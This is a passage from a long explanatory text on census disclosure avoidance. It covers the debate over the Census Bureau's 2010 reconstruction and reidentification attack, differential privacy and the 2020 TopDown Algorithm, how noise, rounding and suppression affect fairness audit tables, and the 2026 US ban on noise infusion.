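These records have no names, so the team added names by matching sex, age and block to databases that the Bureau had bought from commercial data brokers around 2010. This gave each matched name a race and an ethnicity from the reconstruction. The team counted a match as confirmed if the census had that person on that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity. It then repeated the exercise for an attacker whose information on names, addresses, sex and age was as accurate as the census.

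The Bureau's early results became widely known in 2021, when Alabama sued to stop the Bureau's new method of adding noise to census figures. The best-case figures in the table come from Hullman's *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) and Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022). The revised figures come from Abowd and colleagues.

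| Attacker's information | Matches attempted | Matches confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data, early results | about 139 million | 52 million (17% of the population) | 38% |
| Commercial data, revised | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| Best case, early results | 238 million | 179 million (58% of the population) | 75% |
| Best case, revised | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

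### Whether guessing would do as well

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guesswork. They generated 10,000 artificial blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then drew random combinations of age and sex. Of these combinations, 52.6% matched someone on the block. They also calculated that assigning every resident the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9% for a match on all four characteristics. The Bureau had reported 46.48% for its reconstruction with exact ages, so its method seemed to do little better than chance.

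The critics also pointed out that the Bureau had found about three times as many exact matches in large blocks as in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, while chance matches are more likely in blocks with more people. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses about age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time, and the reconstruction got all four characteristics right just over 20% of the time. The critics attributed this mostly to the tables' five-year age groups, because a guess at someone's exact age within a five-year group is right about one time in five.

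Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counts matches wrongly. If a block has one 40-year-old woman, ten random guesses of "woman, 40" all count as hits, although nine describe nobody. The Bureau's method lets each real person match only once. This objection weakens the 52.6% figure, but it doesn't weaken the demand for a comparison with random guessing.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) made the comparison with real census data and also found that simple inference did about as well as the reconstruction. The Bureau's revised results confirm this. With commercial data, assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block gave a correct match in 45.9% of attempts, against 41.2% for the reconstruction. In the best case, the figures were 76.6% for the simple assignment and 77.9% for the reconstruction. The critics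 were right about the headline numbers. Most of the 52 million "re-identified" people, and of the 209 million in the later best case, live on blocks where a guess at their race would have been right anyway.

### Ten men on a block

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) raise a different objection in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*. They imagine a block of ten White, non-Hispanic men, all aged 44. The Bureau's method reconstructs all ten records and attaches the right race to all ten names, which looks like complete success, but nobody can tell which record belongs to which man. If each record also gave the man's relationship to the head of his household, and all ten differed, an attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of picking a given man's record. They conclude that an attacker can identify someone with certainty only where a table shows a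 count of one.

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) estimate in *Escalation of Commitment* that close to 80% of the matches the Bureau attempted in its best case are random. The Bureau attempted a match for 97% of people, but only 17.4% of Americans are the sole person of their sex and age group on their block. *Escalation of Commitment* also calls the confirmation step circular, because the reconstructed records contain no names and the Bureau takes the name it checks against the census from the attacker's file.

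The critics do not agree about how hard reconstruction is. Muralidhar argued in 2022 that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each with different identities. Two years later, he and Ruggles found that subtraction alone recovers everyone in 88% of inhabited blocks. In one Manhattan block, for example, 44 White women were aged 22 to 24 and 43 of them were not Hispanic, so one was. Their share may be higher than the Bureau's 70% because they used seven racial categories and the Bureau used 63. The 2022 and 2024 claims are compatible if the earlier one concerns exact ages, which the block tables mostly don't give.

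Muralidhar and Ruggles argue that the ease of the attack counts against the Bureau. The Bureau had cited advances in computing to justify its change of method, yet anyone could have done these sums in 2010. This is a fair criticism of the Bureau's reasons, but it does not make the tables any safer, because more people can carry out an attack that needs only subtraction.

Another objection is that an attacker recovers only the swapped records, not the original ones, but the swapped file agreed with the original answers for 96.4% of people when ages were grouped. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argued that agencies can prevent reconstruction by withholding figures properly. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, answer that this argument does not apply to the 2010 tables in question, because the Census Bureau withheld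 nothing from them.

### People who differ from their neighbours

The Bureau's strongest evidence concerns people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one on their block. Abowd and colleagues describe a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. An attacker who guesses "White" for everyone there will be right about nine people and wrong about the Asian resident. If her record were missing, the tables would show only nine White residents, so an attacker who gets her race right must have learned it from her own answers.

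The team then looked for people like her across the country. It counted only those who were the only person of their sex and age group on their block, and only blocks where a single list of records fits the tables. Using commercial data, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 587,000 such people and was right for 95.4% of them. Guessing the most common combination of race and ethnicity on the block was right for 3.3%, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right for 20.9%. In the best case, the attack was right for 2.3 million of the 2.4 million people it attempted.

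Neither chance nor circularity explains this result. Each of these people has a unique sex and age group on the block, so an attacker does not have the problem posed by the ten men, of choosing between several identical records. When the Bureau swapped half of all households in an experiment, the overall match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which Ruggles and Van Riper read as a sign that most matches were due to chance. But among the unusual people, the share of correct answers fell from 98% when the Bureau swapped 5% of households to 76% when it swapped half, so their matches did depend on their real answers.

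The 2.3 million are about 1% of the 209 million in the best case. That count is a minimum, because the team used a fraction of the published tables and counted only the clearest cases. In a broader group of 24 million people who differed from most of their neighbours and lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents, the attack was right more than half the time.

The 95% is also too high for a real attacker using commercial data, who would not know which addresses were out of date and would be wrong far more often than one time in twenty. The team's test with commercial data could include only people whom the file had placed on the right block, because the team needed their census answers to know whether they were unusual. Only 106 million of the file's 287 million usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. The figure better fits a neighbour or landlord who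 knows where the person lives and roughly how old she is.

### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what an agency promises. American law forbids the Bureau to publish anything "whereby the data furnished by any particular [individual] can be identified". According to *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023), the Bureau's protections from 1970 to 2010 were meant to stop outsiders from finding out who gave a particular answer, and there is no documented case of anyone doing so. That record is reassuring but hard to interpret, since someone who succeeded would have little reason to announce it. Under the Bureau's newer standard, a table fails if it lets an attacker learn much more about a person than the attacker could have learned without that person's answers, whether or not anyone has tried.

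The two sides also disagree about how much harm is at stake. Ruggles and Van Riper note that race, age and sex are not very sensitive and are often available from voter registers. Ruggles has added that an investigator would give up after noticing that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. Most of the data are wrong when exact ages are used, but an investigator who wants one person's race can check whether that person's block has a single solution.

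Abowd and colleagues say they used race only as an illustration, and that census tables could also expose a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they have not shown this. Muralidhar and Ruggles expect attempts to infer these facts from the tables to fail, because the Bureau did not break down family relationships by age, sex and race for each block. Many different lists of residents would therefore fit the tables.

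Linking two censuses could reveal more, including whether someone is transgender, which neither census asks. *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth* simulates an attacker who reconstructs the 2010 and 2020 censuses of Texas and looks for children whose recorded sex has changed. The simulation assumes that 0.2% of the 3.1 million Texans aged under 8 in 2010 were transgender and would have a different sex recorded in 2020, and that 23% of children stayed at the same address. On those assumptions, 1,424 young people were at risk.

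### Which audit tables resemble census blocks

The attack on the 2010 census used about 16 statistics for every person in the country. The main table of the invented audit has only four counts for 10,000 applicants: selected and rejected in group A, and the same in group B. A vast number of applicant lists fit those counts, and a reader learns nothing about any applicant beyond their group's selection rate. Publishing a confusion matrix for each group would raise the total to eight counts and add little risk, provided none of the counts is very small.

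An audit begins to resemble the census when it reports on many small, overlapping groups. Suppose the organisation has 50 offices and the auditor wants results by office, sex, ten age bands and five origins. That makes 5,000 combinations for 10,000 applicants, or an average of two people in each. Each office then corresponds to a census block. Even if she publishes only tables of two or three characteristics at a time, those tables can determine every record, as the example of the six applicants shows. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, who think the Bureau exaggerated the danger, agree that exact counts for small areas make reconstruction easy.

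The five Swedish files are at the safe end of the range, because nobody could combine them to find even the number of women with a foreign background. The Dutch figures are in the middle, with one group for roughly every 200 students and no exact counts.

An attacker on an audit may also know more than an attacker on a census. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy research, describes attacks on published statistics in which the attacker already knows everyone's full record except for one sensitive attribute, and calls this assumption an important limitation in practice. But the assumption is realistic in an audit with linked data, because the audited organisation is in that position. If Statistics Netherlands had returned exact counts for very small groups, DUO could have learned the origin of individual students from an audit meant to protect them from discrimination.

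The people most at risk are again those who differ from the people around them, and they are often the ones an auditor most wants to study. From the single figure of 10 selected out of 40, a reader can infer only that any given member of the subgroup was probably not selected. If the auditor breaks the figure down by office, most of the 40 will be the only member at their office, and the table will list their individual results. An auditor who can order any table can also expose one person's result by requesting tables for two large groups that differ only by that person. Whoever checks her tables for disclosure therefore has to check each new one against all those already released, including any that the organisation or another auditor has published.

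## Adding random noise: differential privacy in the 2020 census and in audit tables

An organisation that checks each new audit table against the old ones still cannot know what others will publish later. Differential privacy avoids this problem by setting a mathematical limit in advance on how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. The publisher meets the limit by adding random noise to the figures. Computer scientists developed the idea in the mid-2000s, and the US Census Bureau made it the main protection for the 2020 census after the attack on its 2010 tables.

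### The definition and what it promises

Let x and x′ be two sets of records that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that publishes figures with random noise. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by a panel of outside experts, gives the definition. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results E,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E).

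Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget. When ε is 0, changing a person's record doesn't change the probability of any result, so the results carry no information about the data. When ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the record as with another. A common variant adds a tiny number, δ, to the upper bound on each probability, which lets the ratio exceed its limit in very rare cases.

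Suppose a reader of the invented audit knows the decision on every applicant but one, and thinks it equally likely that the model selected or rejected her. At an epsilon of 1, the published figures can raise the reader's confidence from 50% to at most 73%. The maximum is about 52% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 99% at an epsilon of 5. These limits hold whatever else the reader knows and however much computing power the reader has.

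Differential privacy follows the leave-one-out reasoning described earlier, so it does not stop readers from learning about a group and applying what they learn to its members. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) guessed the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters from surnames and local census figures. They were wrong about 15.1% of voters using the published 2010 census and 15.6% using a noisy version with an epsilon of 4.5. This small difference is useful to auditors who rely on such guesses, but it also means that the noise did little to keep voters' race secret.

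The noise also gives no protection against the organisation or an auditor who holds the original records. The limit applies to one record at a time, so if someone applied five times, hiding all five applications would take five times as much noise.

### Laplace noise in the invented audit

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the limit. It adds a random number z to the true figure, with probability proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The spread is b = s/ε, where s is the most that one person's record can change the figure. For a count of selected applicants, s is 1, because changing one decision shifts the true count by one. That shift changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(1/b), or e^ε, as the definition requires.

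The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. If the group sizes are public and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 people, and the noise is no more than 3 people 95% of the time. The table compares this noise with the sampling error that made the earlier interval for the subgroup's rate so wide.

| Standard deviation of the selection rate | Group B (2,000 people) | Subgroup (40 people) |
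|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 1.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Noise, one table at an epsilon of 1 | 0.07 points | 3.5 points |
| Noise, 20 overlapping tables sharing an epsilon of 1 | 1.4 points | 71 points |

With one table, the published gap between groups A and B would nearly always be between 9.8 and 10.2 points. Even for the subgroup, noise would raise the total uncertainty only from 6.8 to 7.7 points.

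The last row follows from the way budgets add up. If an organisation answered the same question a thousand times with fresh noise, the auditor could average the answers and recover the true count. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding the budgets, so k answers with budgets ε₁ to εₖ together satisfy the limit with a budget of ε₁ + … + εₖ. Twenty tables that share a budget of 1 equally get 0.05 each, so each has twenty times as much noise as a single table with the whole budget.

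Tables have to share the privacy budget only when they include the same people. Nobody belongs to both A and B, so the auditor can use the full budget on each group. But the subgroup lies inside group B, and publishing separate counts for both would expose its members to a total privacy loss of 2. She can avoid this by publishing one count for the subgroup's 40 members and another for the remaining 1,960, then adding them. This raises the noise in group B's total to 2 people, which is only 0.1 percentage points.

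Noise and sampling error are equal when a group has

n = 2k²/(ε² × p(1 − p))

members, where k is the number of overlapping tables and p is the selection rate. For a rate of 25% and an epsilon of 1, that is about 11 people with one table and about 4,300 with twenty. The number of questions matters far more than most people would guess, because it enters the formula squared.

An alternative is noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which grows only with the square root of the number of tables. It needs a small δ and adds more noise to a single count, about 6 or 7 people with a δ of one in ten billion and an epsilon of 1. Switching to it therefore reduces the noise only when there are more than about 20 tables, and the census needed far more.

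### How the Census Bureau added noise

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains how the Bureau's program, the TopDown Algorithm, produced the figures that states use to draw voting districts. The program first turned the census into a table with a cell for every combination of block, living arrangement, race, Hispanic origin and age (under 18 or adult). The table had 11.9 billion cells for about 331 million people, so nearly all the cells were empty.

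The program then measured the population of the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. Tracts are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people, and each is divided into block groups. At each of these six levels, the program computed up to 11 sets of counts, from the total population to the full list of 2,016 combinations, and added Gaussian noise to every count. If it had measured only the blocks and added them up, the noise from thousands of blocks would have accumulated in the county and state totals.

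Everyone appears at all six levels, so the levels had to share one budget. The Bureau's first trial version, in October 2019, had an epsilon of 4 for people and 2 for housing. After complaints about accuracy, the Bureau raised these to 17.14 and 2.47 in the final version. The table shows how the Bureau split the budget for people, and the average error when it ran the final settings on the 2010 census.

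| Level | Share of the budget | Average error in total population |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none (exact) |
| States | 35.1% | none (exact) |
| Counties | 10.9% | 1.8 people |
| Tracts | 16.8% | 1.9 people |
| Block groups | 30.6% | 16.0 people |
| Blocks | 4.0% | 4.9 people |

Block groups have the largest error because the program used its own version of them, redrawn to fit towns better. To get counts for the official block groups, the Bureau had to add and subtract pieces, each with its own error.

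The Bureau left three kinds of figures exact: each state's population, the number of homes on each block, and the number and type of occupied institutions on each block, such as prisons and dormitories. The Constitution requires a population count to divide seats in Congress among the states, and the Bureau already gives local governments address counts for each block. The privacy guarantee does not cover these exact figures, and partly for reasons like this, *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the system affects voting districts, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood".

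Taken literally, an epsilon of 17 lets the odds about a person change by a factor of more than 20 million, which is almost no guarantee of privacy. Some facts are better protected than the total suggests. For example, a person's block within a block group affects only the block-level answers, which received 4% of the privacy budget, equivalent to an epsilon of about 3. The National Academies nevertheless concluded that it was unclear whether budgets this high "provide much actual protection".

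### Why the correction causes bias

The noisy county totals did not add up to the noisy state totals, and many counts were negative. The program therefore corrected the noisy answers from the top down. It first calculated national figures that were as close as possible to the noisy answers, contained no negative numbers and matched the exact figures. It rounded these to whole numbers, held them constant, and did the same for the states, which had to add up to the national figures. It continued in this way down to the blocks and ended with one artificial record per person.

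The noise alone causes no bias, because an empty block is as likely to get −3 as +3. But the program then raises negative counts to zero, so empty blocks gain people on average. Because each state's total is fixed, more populous blocks tend to lose people as a result. In the Bureau's test on the 2010 census, 191,175 blocks that could have had residents but had none gained an average of 2.7 people each.

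The correction also removed a lot of error. So little of the privacy budget went to the total population of each block that the noise in that answer had a standard deviation of about 90 people. The program reduced the average error to 5 people by using the other answers, the totals for larger areas, and the rule against negative counts. However, this introduced bias and left errors that no simple formula describes.

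In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Bureau officials Abowd and Hawes attribute the bias to the decision to produce records, not to differential privacy. The Bureau's existing software needed records to make tables, and since a record cannot stand for −1.3 people, the noisy counts had to be corrected to non-negative whole numbers. They are right about the mathematics, but census users had to work with the corrected figures whatever caused the bias.

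The program also processed people and homes separately, so some blocks had residents but only vacant homes, and others had occupied homes but no residents.

### Voting districts and mixed neighbourhoods

American voting districts must have nearly equal populations, so small errors can matter in court. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested the effect of noise using many thousands of realistic, computer-drawn district maps. They drew the maps from the published 2010 census and from two trial versions of it with added noise, at epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5.

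With a privacy-loss budget of 12.2, the Bureau's program changed the population of an average precinct (the area served by a polling place) by 18 people, or 1%. The errors were partly systematic. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people and racially uniform ones tended to gain them, possibly because the Bureau had tuned the program for the largest racial group in each area. Of 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts that were within 0.1% of equal population in the noisy data, 9,915 exceeded that limit in the published census.

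The Bureau then raised the budget and changed the correction, and the researchers repeated their tests. In the states they studied, errors in the population of existing congressional districts had ranged from −2,153 to 2,164 people, and with the final settings they ranged from −216 to 319. The bias against mixed precincts fell by about half. It persisted because precincts are not one of the program's six levels.

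Total populations were a fair basis for comparison, because the Bureau's earlier swapping of households had left every block's population unchanged. Because the swapping had altered the data on race, the differences in racial make-up that the team found are between two altered versions of the census, and some may be errors in the older one.

One of the tests shows a risk for auditors who infer race from proxies. The team guessed voters' race from surnames and block-level census figures in East Ramapo, a school district in New York State, and drew 10,000 maps dividing the district into nine voting wards. According to the published census, 6,774 of these maps had two wards with a Black and Hispanic majority. With noisy data at an epsilon of 12.2, 56% of those 6,774 maps appeared to have only one. Guesses made from noisy data were about as accurate as before across North Carolina, but they were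 biased in East Ramapo.

A later paper, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), used the raw noisy answers and two independent runs of the new system to estimate the errors of both that system and the older method, swapping. It found that the new system was about as accurate as swapping. The new system's errors were generally no greater than the census's other errors, such as failing to count some people, but could be fairly large in places with few residents.

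### Death rates and school funding

Health researchers divide deaths by population, so an error in a small population changes the death rate a lot. If noise turns 50 residents into 40, the rate rises by a quarter. In 2020, Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery calculated county death rates with the Bureau's first trial data and found large changes for racial minorities, especially in small and rural counties. A year later, Krieger and colleagues studied early deaths in Massachusetts, grouping census tracts by income and race. The gap in early death rates between the most and least privileged fifths was almost the same with and without the noise.

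The two results are compatible because errors largely cancel out when researchers combine many tracts, while the error in a single small county remains. The first study also used a much smaller privacy budget than the final census did, so its figures overstate the problem in the published data.

In 2022, Steed and colleagues compared privacy noise with the error already in government figures. They simulated how the US government distributes money to school districts based on estimates of the number of poor children. Existing errors in the estimates sent about $1 billion a year to the wrong districts. Noise at an epsilon of 0.1, a far stricter setting than the census used, added about $50 million. This is good evidence against treating the original figures as the truth, as many critics of the census do. However, a small district can still lose a lot of money because of noise, even if the national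 total hardly changes.

### The Bureau's replies and the raw answers

Abowd and Hawes defend the final system as accurate. In towns and other local areas with fewer than 250 people, they report an average error of 1.5 people in total population, which they call trivial compared with the census's other errors. They also argue that the alternative, swapping, was less accurate. When the Bureau tested a heavier form of swapping on the 2010 census, the average error in the number of people aged 18 to 64 was 494, compared with 13 under differential privacy.

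The Bureau also ran its attack on both versions, assuming an attacker with excellent information. For people whose race differed from the most common one on their block and who were unique there in sex and age, the attacker was right 81% of the time with the original 2010 tables, 33% with heavier swapping and 24% with differential privacy. The noise therefore protects the people most at risk from this attack, even though the formal limit is so weak. The Bureau chose how to set up the swapping, so another form of it might do better.

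Differential privacy also let the Bureau be more open about its methods. It had always kept the details of its swapping secret because they would help an attacker. With differential privacy, it could publish its program code and the exact distribution of the noise, so researchers could in principle allow for the noise in their calculations. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) warns that if they don't, their results will be biased or seem more certain than they are.

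Researchers could not easily make that allowance with the corrected figures, so in 2021 dozens of them asked for the raw noisy answers. The Bureau released these in 2023, first for a trial run on the 2010 census and then for the 2020 voting-district data. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023), in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users*, welcomed the release but found the files very hard to use. They had to take the meaning of the codes from the Bureau's software. The Bureau's chief scientist had told a court that the files would be "practically unusable" for outsiders in their original format.

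The raw answers also contain several estimates of the same number. For example, an area's Hispanic population is the answer to one question and can also be calculated by adding up the answers within each of four others. McCartan and colleagues combined such estimates by weighting each by one divided by its variance, so the noisiest counted least. Even then, the data need further statistical modelling. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues found the raw answers too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people.

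### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies' panel supported stronger protection but strongly criticized how the Bureau had introduced it. The Bureau chose the method late, had not tested it in a census and had no fallback. The second major set of results came out in May 2023, nearly two years after the first instead of the usual few months. It had 36 kinds of tables for individual blocks, down from 73 in 2010.

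The panel also found a case in which noise had made figures useless. The Bureau added noise, at an epsilon of 3, to its published measures of how well the census had gone in each tract. Three of these measures were percentages covering the main ways of getting answers from people who had not replied at first, so they should have added up to about 100. In many tracts the sums were far from 100. The panel could not imagine a plausible attack that would have justified so much noise.

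For 2030 it recommended exact population totals for every unit of government, however small. It considered differential privacy useful for one-off tasks, such as protecting the results of a single research project, but hard to apply to data that thousands of people use in ways nobody can list in advance. After trying differential privacy on death statistics, Britain's Office for National Statistics similarly found that independent noise works best for a limited set of results known ahead of time.

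### Audits with few questions about large groups

That description fits the invented audit's main table well. The auditor wants a few selection rates for groups of thousands, and she can list them before anyone adds noise. She needs no artificial records, so she can publish the noisy counts as they are, even a negative one, and avoid the bias of the census. She can also allow for the noise with one short formula:

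total error² = sampling error² + noise².

Error rates need slightly more noise. If the group sizes are public, changing a person's record can lower one cell of the confusion matrix and raise another, so s is 2 instead of 1. For group B, which has 800 qualified people, noise at an epsilon of 1 would move the false negative rate by only about 0.3 points.

Noise does cause the same trouble with legal thresholds in audit tables. Because the true ratio of the selection rates is exactly at the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, noise would push the published ratio below it about half the time. The noise is tiny compared with sampling error, but a regulator who treats 0.8 as a strict cutoff would be deciding the case by chance. Auditors can avoid this by publishing the ratio with its margin of error, and regulators can avoid it by not relying on the threshold alone.

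An audit also raises a problem of trust that the census mostly did not. If the audited organisation adds the noise, it can draw random numbers repeatedly and publish the most flattering result, and an outsider who sees only that result could not detect this. It is safer for the auditor or a third party to add the noise, or for both sides to settle the random numbers before anyone sees the counts.

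### Intersecting groups

An auditor who wants to compare many small groups faces the same problem that drew complaints about the census. The earlier breakdown by office, sex, age and origin has 5,000 combinations, and the model selected an average of about one person in each. At an epsilon of 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the individual counts are nearly useless.

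Adding up the cells helps less than the auditor might hope. An office has on average 200 applicants spread across 100 cells, so the noise in its total is about 14 people, or 7 points of its selection rate, which is twice the sampling error. If group B is one of the five origins, its total is the sum of 1,000 cells and has noise of about 45 people, or 2.2 points. The noise would have been 0.07 points if she had asked about the group directly.

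The auditor can use the Bureau's solution and assign half the privacy budget to the comparison between A and B and the rest to offices and smaller groups. Group B's rate, taken from its own table, would then have noise of only 0.14 points. She has to choose before she sees the data, and any figures she leaves out of the plan will be less accurate, as those for precincts were in the census. The Bureau tuned its program so that the share of the largest racial group in an area would usually be within five percentage points of the truth. An auditor looking for discrimination should instead set her accuracy target for the smallest group she intends to test.

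Exact group sizes can also reveal information about individuals. The total of 40 reveals little about anyone, but a table of 5,000 exact sizes would show where someone is the only person of her age, sex and origin in an office. If the sizes also need noise, the auditor has to divide one noisy number by another, which can give results as odd as the Bureau's percentages for tracts.

Correcting impossible figures would do the most damage. Suppose 20 overlapping tables share an epsilon of 1, and the organisation replaces negative counts for the subgroup with 0 and counts above 40 with 40. The true count is 10, but the corrected count would average almost 14. On average, the subgroup's selection rate would appear as about 35% instead of 25%, and its gap with group B would shrink from 15 points to about 5.

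### Private audits of online platforms

Large platforms have so many users that they can add noise to group statistics with little loss of accuracy. *Having Your Privacy Cake and Eating It Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes a way for outsiders to audit the algorithms that decide who sees an advert or a post. The auditor submits an advert, such as one for a job, and the platform's algorithm scores how relevant it is to users in different groups. The platform then returns only the distribution of scores in each group, with enough noise added to make it differentially private. The auditor doesn't see any individual user's score, and the platform doesn't have to reveal its code.

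For one measure of fairness, they calculate that protecting privacy requires about four times as many users to reach the same accuracy with typical settings, and at most 6.34 times as many. A platform can usually find that many users easily, but an employer with 40 applicants from a small group cannot find another 120. The scheme also relies on the platform to run the real algorithm and report the results honestly, and adding noise does not ensure either.

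Meta already uses differential privacy for a related purpose. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it built a system to make the audience for housing adverts more like the people eligible to see them. The system estimates users' race from surname and location, adds noise to the totals and adjusts who sees the adverts. When Imana and other researchers evaluated it in 2025, they had no special access to those totals and had to buy adverts like any other customer. They found that the system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person.

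## Rounding, grouping and withholding: the American ban on noise in 2026

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with noise. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau, banned adding noise to new statistics. It told the Bureau to use coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) or, failing that, suppression (withholding some figures). Statistics Netherlands used both in the student-grant audit.

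Both methods give readers less information, whereas noise alters it. If an organisation rounds 804 to 800 and says so, the figure is imprecise but true. If it adds noise and publishes 803, the figure looks exact but is wrong, although a reader who knows how the publisher generated the noise can estimate the likely error.

### Rounding the audit to the nearest ten

Suppose the organisation in the invented audit rounds every count to the nearest 10. The main counts all end in 0 already, so the table looks the same. But a reader can now tell only that the number of selected applicants shown as 800 is between 795 and 805, and that the total shown as 2,000 is between 1,995 and 2,005. Group B's selection rate therefore lies between 795/2,005 and 805/1,995, or about 39.7% and 40.4%. The gap with group A lies between 9.6 and 10.4 points, a much narrower range than the one from sampling error. The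 ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.81, so the reader can't tell whether it meets a strict four-fifths test.

The model could have selected between 5 and 15 of the 35 to 45 people in the subgroup, so the subgroup's selection rate could be from 11% to 43%. (The upper end is 40% if the reader knows that the organisation always rounds a 5 up.) The subgroup may be doing far worse than the rest of group B or slightly better.

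If the table also gives the subgroup's rejections, rounded to 30, the range narrows to between 12.5% and 37.5%, because selections and rejections must add up to the group's size. Each additional rounded figure restores some of the lost detail, which an attacker can use as easily as an auditor can.

### How one hidden count takes others with it

If the organisation instead withholds every count below 11, it withholds only one figure for group B, the count of 10 selected members in the subgroup.

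| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Rest of group B | 790 | 1,170 | 1,960 |
| Group B | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Hiding only the 10 doesn't protect it, because a reader can subtract 30 from 40 or 790 from 800. The organisation also has to hide other figures so that nobody can calculate the 10, a step called secondary suppression. Hiding the 30 and the 790 blocks both subtractions, but a reader can still subtract 1,170 from 1,200 to get the 30, and then use the 30 to get the 10. The organisation therefore has to hide all four inner figures. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, a guide for North Carolina's data users, warns that such gaps can spread from one table to others.

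An auditor who knows the rule can still learn a little. At least one hidden count must be below 11, so the model selected either at most 10 of the 40 or at least 30. The subgroup therefore fared either very badly or very well, but the auditor can't tell which.

A rule like this also hides bad results more readily than good ones. The organisation withholds the subgroup's figures because the model selected so few of its members. At group B's rate of 40%, the model would have selected 16 people and rejected 24, and the organisation would have published both counts. Applying the threshold to the size of the group instead of the number selected would avoid this, but rates near 0% or 100% would need an exception because they reveal the outcome of almost every member.

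### The order and its guidance

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, bans noise infusion, which it defines as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The ban covers all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles figures such as gross domestic product. These agencies must prefer coarsening and may use suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of a product. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal and leaves the laws on confidentiality in force.

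The order doesn't specify which techniques count as noise. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee that clears its releases, settled this on 31 July in document DS025. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, DS025 bans swapping records or values, and using synthetic data (artificial records drawn from a statistical model), as the final protection for a published product. Staff can still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or test code, for example. The ban therefore covers both the method used in 2020 and the swapping that the Bureau used for the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010.

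The Bureau can still draw a random sample of the records and use probabilistic rounding, which rounds a count up or down at random, with odds that keep the average equal to the original count. For example, 14 has a 60% chance of becoming 10 and a 40% chance of becoming 20. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the Bureau permits such methods because they leave the underlying records intact. But adding noise to a finished table also leaves the records intact, so it is hard to see a statistical reason to ban that and allow probabilistic rounding. The Bureau will approve probabilistic rounding product by product and will not allow it for the 2030 census.

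### Releases up to December 2026

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey covering income, housing, health insurance and other subjects. It produces one-year estimates for places with at least 65,000 people and five-year estimates for places of any size. The Census Bureau (2025) had scheduled the previous one-year estimates for 11 September, but in August the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no date for the next ones because it was still assessing the order's impact. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protested in September that the delay was "a direct result" of the order.

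The one-year estimates came out on 29 October, seven weeks later in the year than the previous set. Census State Data Centers (2026) shared an announcement that called them the survey's first release under the new policy. The Census Bureau (2026) kept the population threshold of 65,000 and promised supplementary estimates for places with at least 20,000 people. The delay that critics called "indefinite" in August is therefore over, although a release can cover the same places with less detailed tables.

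The five-year estimates matter more to small places, which have no other estimates. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027. These estimates normally appear in December, but the Census Bureau (2026) had scheduled the previous release for 29 January, so the new ones may come out no later in the year than the previous ones.

The first five-year estimates affected by the ban will mix four years of data protected under the old rules with one year under the new. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2029 five-year estimates to be the first entirely free of noise. If those cover 2025 to 2029, they would normally appear at the end of 2030. Until then, anyone comparing two sets of estimates will have to consider whether a change comes from the population or from the method.

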